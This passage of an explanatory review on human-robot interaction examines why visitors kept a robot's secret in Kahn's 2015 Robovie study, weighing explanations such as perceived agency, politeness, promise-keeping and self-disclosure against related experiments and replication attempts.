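A larger study of 240 adults separately varied whether Robovie's speech, movement and gaze came from the robot or from an operator. Of the three, speech raised the agency that people attributed to the robot. So whether people suspected that an operator was talking for the robot probably matters more than whether they suspected that one was steering it.

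These results don't show whether people keep the secret for the operator's sake or for Robovie's, because Gary measured what people thought Robovie deserved and not what they felt they owed the operator. Researchers could test this by telling half the visitors before the tour that a colleague speaks through Robovie, and the other half that nobody does. If people keep the secret for the operator's sake, more of the first group should keep it. If they keep it for Robovie's sake, Gary's results suggest that fewer of the first group should, because they would see less of a mind in the robot.

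Gary's last study is more relevant to the moral side of secret-keeping. Forty-eight adults watched a seven-minute video, again with one of the two descriptions of Robovie, and then answered an interviewer's questions about credit and fairness. They said that Robovie could be in an unfair situation, and were more willing to say so if they believed that it controlled its own behaviour, but they also said that it could not experience unfairness.

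People hold similar views about the dead, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. A publisher who leaves a dead composer's name off a score treats the composer unfairly, although the composer will never feel it. In the same way, a participant could think it unfair to expose Robovie while doubting that Robovie would mind. This gives Kahn's interpretation some support, because people can then feel they owe a robot something without believing that it has feelings. However, Gary's participants were judging someone else's encounter on video, and they gave up nothing by being generous.

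Researchers can now also do without the operator. The robot that children played with in *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was entirely autonomous. One program transcribed the child's speech, a large language model composed the reply, and another program spoke it. With a robot like that as the guide, an experimenter could truthfully tell visitors that nobody was listening in. Some might not believe it, but the experimenter could ask them afterwards whether they did.

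### Politeness and the feeling of being watched

People extend some courtesies even to machines. Perhaps the people who kept Robovie's secret were only embarrassed to be rude by exposing its failing in front of it, and would have told the experimenter in the corridor. Offending a chatty robot may also feel more awkward than offending one that recites facts, which would explain why more people kept the secret for the chatty version.

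*Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, by Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues, appeared in the same 2015 conference proceedings as Kahn's paper and examines how a robot's company affects people's honesty. Participants did a simple task that tempted them to cheat. They saw dots on the two halves of a square for 1.25 seconds and had to say which half held more. One half always had 15 dots, and the other had 14, 12 or 10.

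In the first of three blocks of 42 rounds, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and 1 cent for a wrong one. In the second block, they earned 10 cents whenever they chose the right side and 1 cent whenever they chose the left, although the instructions still asked them to be accurate. The third block reversed the sides. If each side had more dots in half of the rounds, someone who answered every round of the second block correctly would earn $2.31, while someone who always chose the right side would earn $4.20.

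Some participants did the task alone, some with a human experimenter in the room, and some with a robot, an expressive head with a pair of eyes on a screen. The robot looked around at random and turned toward the participant on every fourth move. The experimenter followed on-screen prompts about where to look, so the two behaved alike. Neither could see the participant's answers.

People cheated in all three situations, but the robot's presence reduced cheating as much as the human's did. So Robovie's presence could well have affected what people told the experimenter, though it would more likely have made them honest than kept them quiet. The rudimentary Robovie was presumably also in the room, and most people still told its secret, so a robot's presence alone cannot be enough to keep people quiet.

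A narrower version of the explanation is still possible, in which people feel awkward only in front of a sociable robot. But anyone who hesitates to embarrass the sociable Robovie but not the rudimentary one is already treating the sociable one as a social partner. That is part of what Kahn and his co-authors claim, though it falls well short of intimacy.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that people felt significantly less guilty after cheating in front of the robot than in front of the human, although they cheated about equally little beside either one. Similar behavior toward a robot and a human therefore does not show similar feelings toward them. Kahn's participants kept Robovie's secret and the human guide's at similar rates (59% and 67%), but they could still have felt differently about the two.

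An easy way to test the politeness explanation would be to question half the participants in front of Robovie and half in another room. If far fewer people kept the secret in the other room, it would be hard to describe the secret-keeping as loyalty.

### Keeping one's word to anyone

Some people keep a promise no matter who they made it to, because they care about being reliable. That alone cannot explain why so few people kept the rudimentary Robovie's secret, but the two groups may have replied differently to the same request. If more people said "I promise" to the sociable Robovie, their wish to be reliable could explain much of the gap without any attachment to the robot.

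Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested whether people trust a robot's promise. In the study, 162 students at the University of Pisa each played a game for money with one of three partners: a very realistic humanoid robot called FACE, a human actress, or a box that played recorded speech. The student could leave the game, which gave both players €5, or stay in and let the partner choose. The partner could then keep €14 and leave the student with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave the partner €10 and the student €12, unless the die showed a one, in which case the student got nothing.

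If the partner rolls, the participant can expect an average of

$$\frac{5}{6} \times 12 + \frac{1}{6} \times 0 = 10 \text{ euros}.$$

If $q$ is the probability that the partner will roll, staying in is worth $10q$ euros on average, which is more than the certain €5 only when $q$ is above one half. So a participant who stays in, and isn't seeking risk, thinks the partner is more likely than not to behave decently.

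Before the choice, the partner either said it would roll ("I will roll the dice") or only wished the participant luck ("Good luck!"). Afterwards, participants rated how human the partner had seemed.

| Share who stayed in | No promise | Promise | No promise, partner seemed more human | Promise, partner seemed more human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (FACE) | 76% | 84% | 85% | 100% |
| Human actress | 54% | 68% | 53% | 86% |
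| Computer box | 74% | 79% | 80% | 79% |

Cominelli and colleagues found that a promise made no significant difference for any of the partners when they counted all participants. It seemed to matter only to those who had found the robot or the actress relatively human, and the evidence for the robot is weak. Among people who found the robot relatively human, 11 of the 13 who heard no promise stayed in, as did all ten who heard one. Participants also rated their partner's humanness only after the game, so deciding to trust the robot may have made it seem more human.

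The Pisa study also differs from Kahn's in who made the promise. The Pisa students decided whether to rely on a robot's word, while Robovie's visitors decided whether to keep their own. Still, the two patterns look similar. People seem to give the same words more weight when the speaker comes across as someone rather than something, and Robovie's request for secrecy may have worked this way.

The results for the actress support the worry that a human who has to match a robot is a poor standard of comparison. Participants trusted her less often than the robot (60% against 80%) and rated her humanness at only 4.96 out of 7. She wore the robot's wig and clothes and had to speak set lines without facial expression. Kahn's human guide was presumably much livelier, since the tour was meant to be highly social.

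If people applied the same standards to everyone, they should also be as honest toward a robot as toward a person. In *Can Robots Trust Us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) had people play a coin-toss game that tempts players to cheat. Their partners were a human, a humanoid avatar on a screen and a machine-like robot. The researchers also varied the size of the partners' pupils, using contact lenses for the human, because earlier work had found that people are more honest with partners who have large pupils.

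In preliminary results, 200 European participants were more honest toward the human than toward the artificial partners. Large pupils seemed to widen this difference and small pupils to reduce it. The 75 Japanese participants were about equally dishonest toward all the partners, except for a slight difference between the avatar and the human when the pupils were small.

The European results are evidence against the explanation that people kept Robovie's secret out of a general habit of good conduct, regardless of who the other party was. They also make it a little more impressive that 59% kept the secret, because doing so meant being less than open with a human experimenter for a robot's sake. If people usually favour humans, they should have been inclined to tell. But the coin-toss game involves cheating for one's own gain, and Diana and colleagues did not have the robot make friends with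 anyone first. The Japanese results also suggest that an experiment in Seattle may not be a good guide to how people elsewhere would treat Robovie.

### When people confide in robots

Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati (2011), in *Secret-sharing*, tested whether children would tell a robot a secret, to learn whether robots could one day help interview children who may have been maltreated. An investigator told each child, aged four to six, a secret and asked them not to share it. During a break in a game of follow-the-leader, the adult and the humanoid robot playing with the child each tried to get the child to reveal it, using up to five prompts. The children seemed about as willing to tell the robot as the adult and needed similar amounts of prompting, though the numerical results were inconclusive.

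This experiment nearly reverses Kahn's. A person tells the child a secret and the robot asks about it, so a child who reveals it to the robot betrays a person's confidence. The similar results for robot and adult questioners could mean that the children accepted the robot as a proper conversation partner, or that children of this age are poor at keeping secrets from anyone.

Adults do make a distinction. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, ran three experiments in which everyone answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot called NAO, and a voice assistant in a loudspeaker. One experimenter played the human and secretly operated both machines, using a common script. Overall, people disclosed more to the human than to the machines. They also rated how much they had disclosed to each, on a scale from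 1 to 7:

| Average self-rated disclosure | Human | Robot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (26 people) | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| Experiment 2 (27 people) | 4.12 | 3.87 | 2.97 |
| Experiment 3 (61 people) | 3.63 | 3.26 | 2.98 |

The robot ranked between the human and the voice assistant every time. The 2015 results had a similar order, with a person slightly ahead of a sociable robot and a less sociable machine behind both, although the differences here are much smaller. Because the robot and the voice assistant asked the same questions, the ranking also suggests that having a body makes some difference. But someone could tell NAO a great deal without feeling any duty to protect it.

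In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same recordings, using software to sort the answers by meaning. They found three themes in each experiment, and no theme came up significantly more often with one listener than with another. But the themes closely match the topics of the questions. In the first experiment, for example, the listeners asked about academic assessment, student finances and balancing university with the rest of life, and the software found themes of lecturers' feedback, financial independence and university-life balance. Because the experimenters had assigned topics to listeners at random, the themes were bound to come out fairly even, so this result is not good evidence that the listener matters less. To find out whether people choose to tell robots different things, researchers would have to let participants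 choose the subject.

Chiang and colleagues also cite studies in which people met a robot repeatedly, disclosed more to it over time, and came to see it as more socially capable. These studies support Kahn's forecast of increasing intimacy better than a single 20-minute tour could, though they again concern what people tell a robot and not what they would do for it.

### Robots that confide, and attempts to repeat the experiment

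Some newer experiments have a robot admit to difficulties, as Robovie did. Flanagan and colleagues had 100 children aged 6 to 10 take turns with a robot in a tablet game about digging for gold. Every two minutes, the robot had a camera failure or did not know what to do. It asked some children for help, and with others it only mentioned the problem and guessed. It also either reported the problem neutrally or said it felt scared or stressed.

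Children trusted the robot more when it asked for help than when it only disclosed the problem. When the robot expressed emotion, asking for help also made children feel closer to it. *On sharing and caring*, which reports an earlier experiment with 293 children at a science museum, similarly found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them questions. Neither experiment tested whether children would protect the robot from exposure.

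Robovie admitted a failing and also asked people to keep it secret, and the request may partly explain why the sociable version was effective. A useful follow-up experiment could have Robovie mention its failing without asking for anything. People who then kept it to themselves would be doing so of their own accord, which is more like what friends do.

Only one attempt to repeat the 2015 experiment itself appears to have been published. Wijnen, Lemaignan and Bremner moved the tour into virtual reality and made some other changes (*Towards using Virtual Reality for Replicating HRI Studies*, 2020). Their participants viewed the robot's behaviours quite differently from how Kahn's participants had viewed the guides, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about whether virtual reality suits such experiments. It's also hard to draw a conclusion about secret-keeping, because the virtual setting,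 the other changes or a fragile original result could each explain the difference.

Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, report that Wijnen and colleagues thought they had probably not followed the original closely enough. Plomin and colleagues' own experiment does not rule out virtual reality as an explanation. A wheeled robot led 30 people around an art gallery, either physically, in virtual reality or on an ordinary screen, and neither trust nor engagement differed significantly between the settings. But with about ten people in each setting, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. For self-reported engagement, Plomin and colleagues report a statistical power of 27%, or roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed.

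More than a decade later, there seems to be no published replication with a physical robot. Even a small one would be worth doing. If the true gap between the two versions of Robovie is anywhere near 48 percentage points, an experiment with 27 people per condition would very probably detect it.
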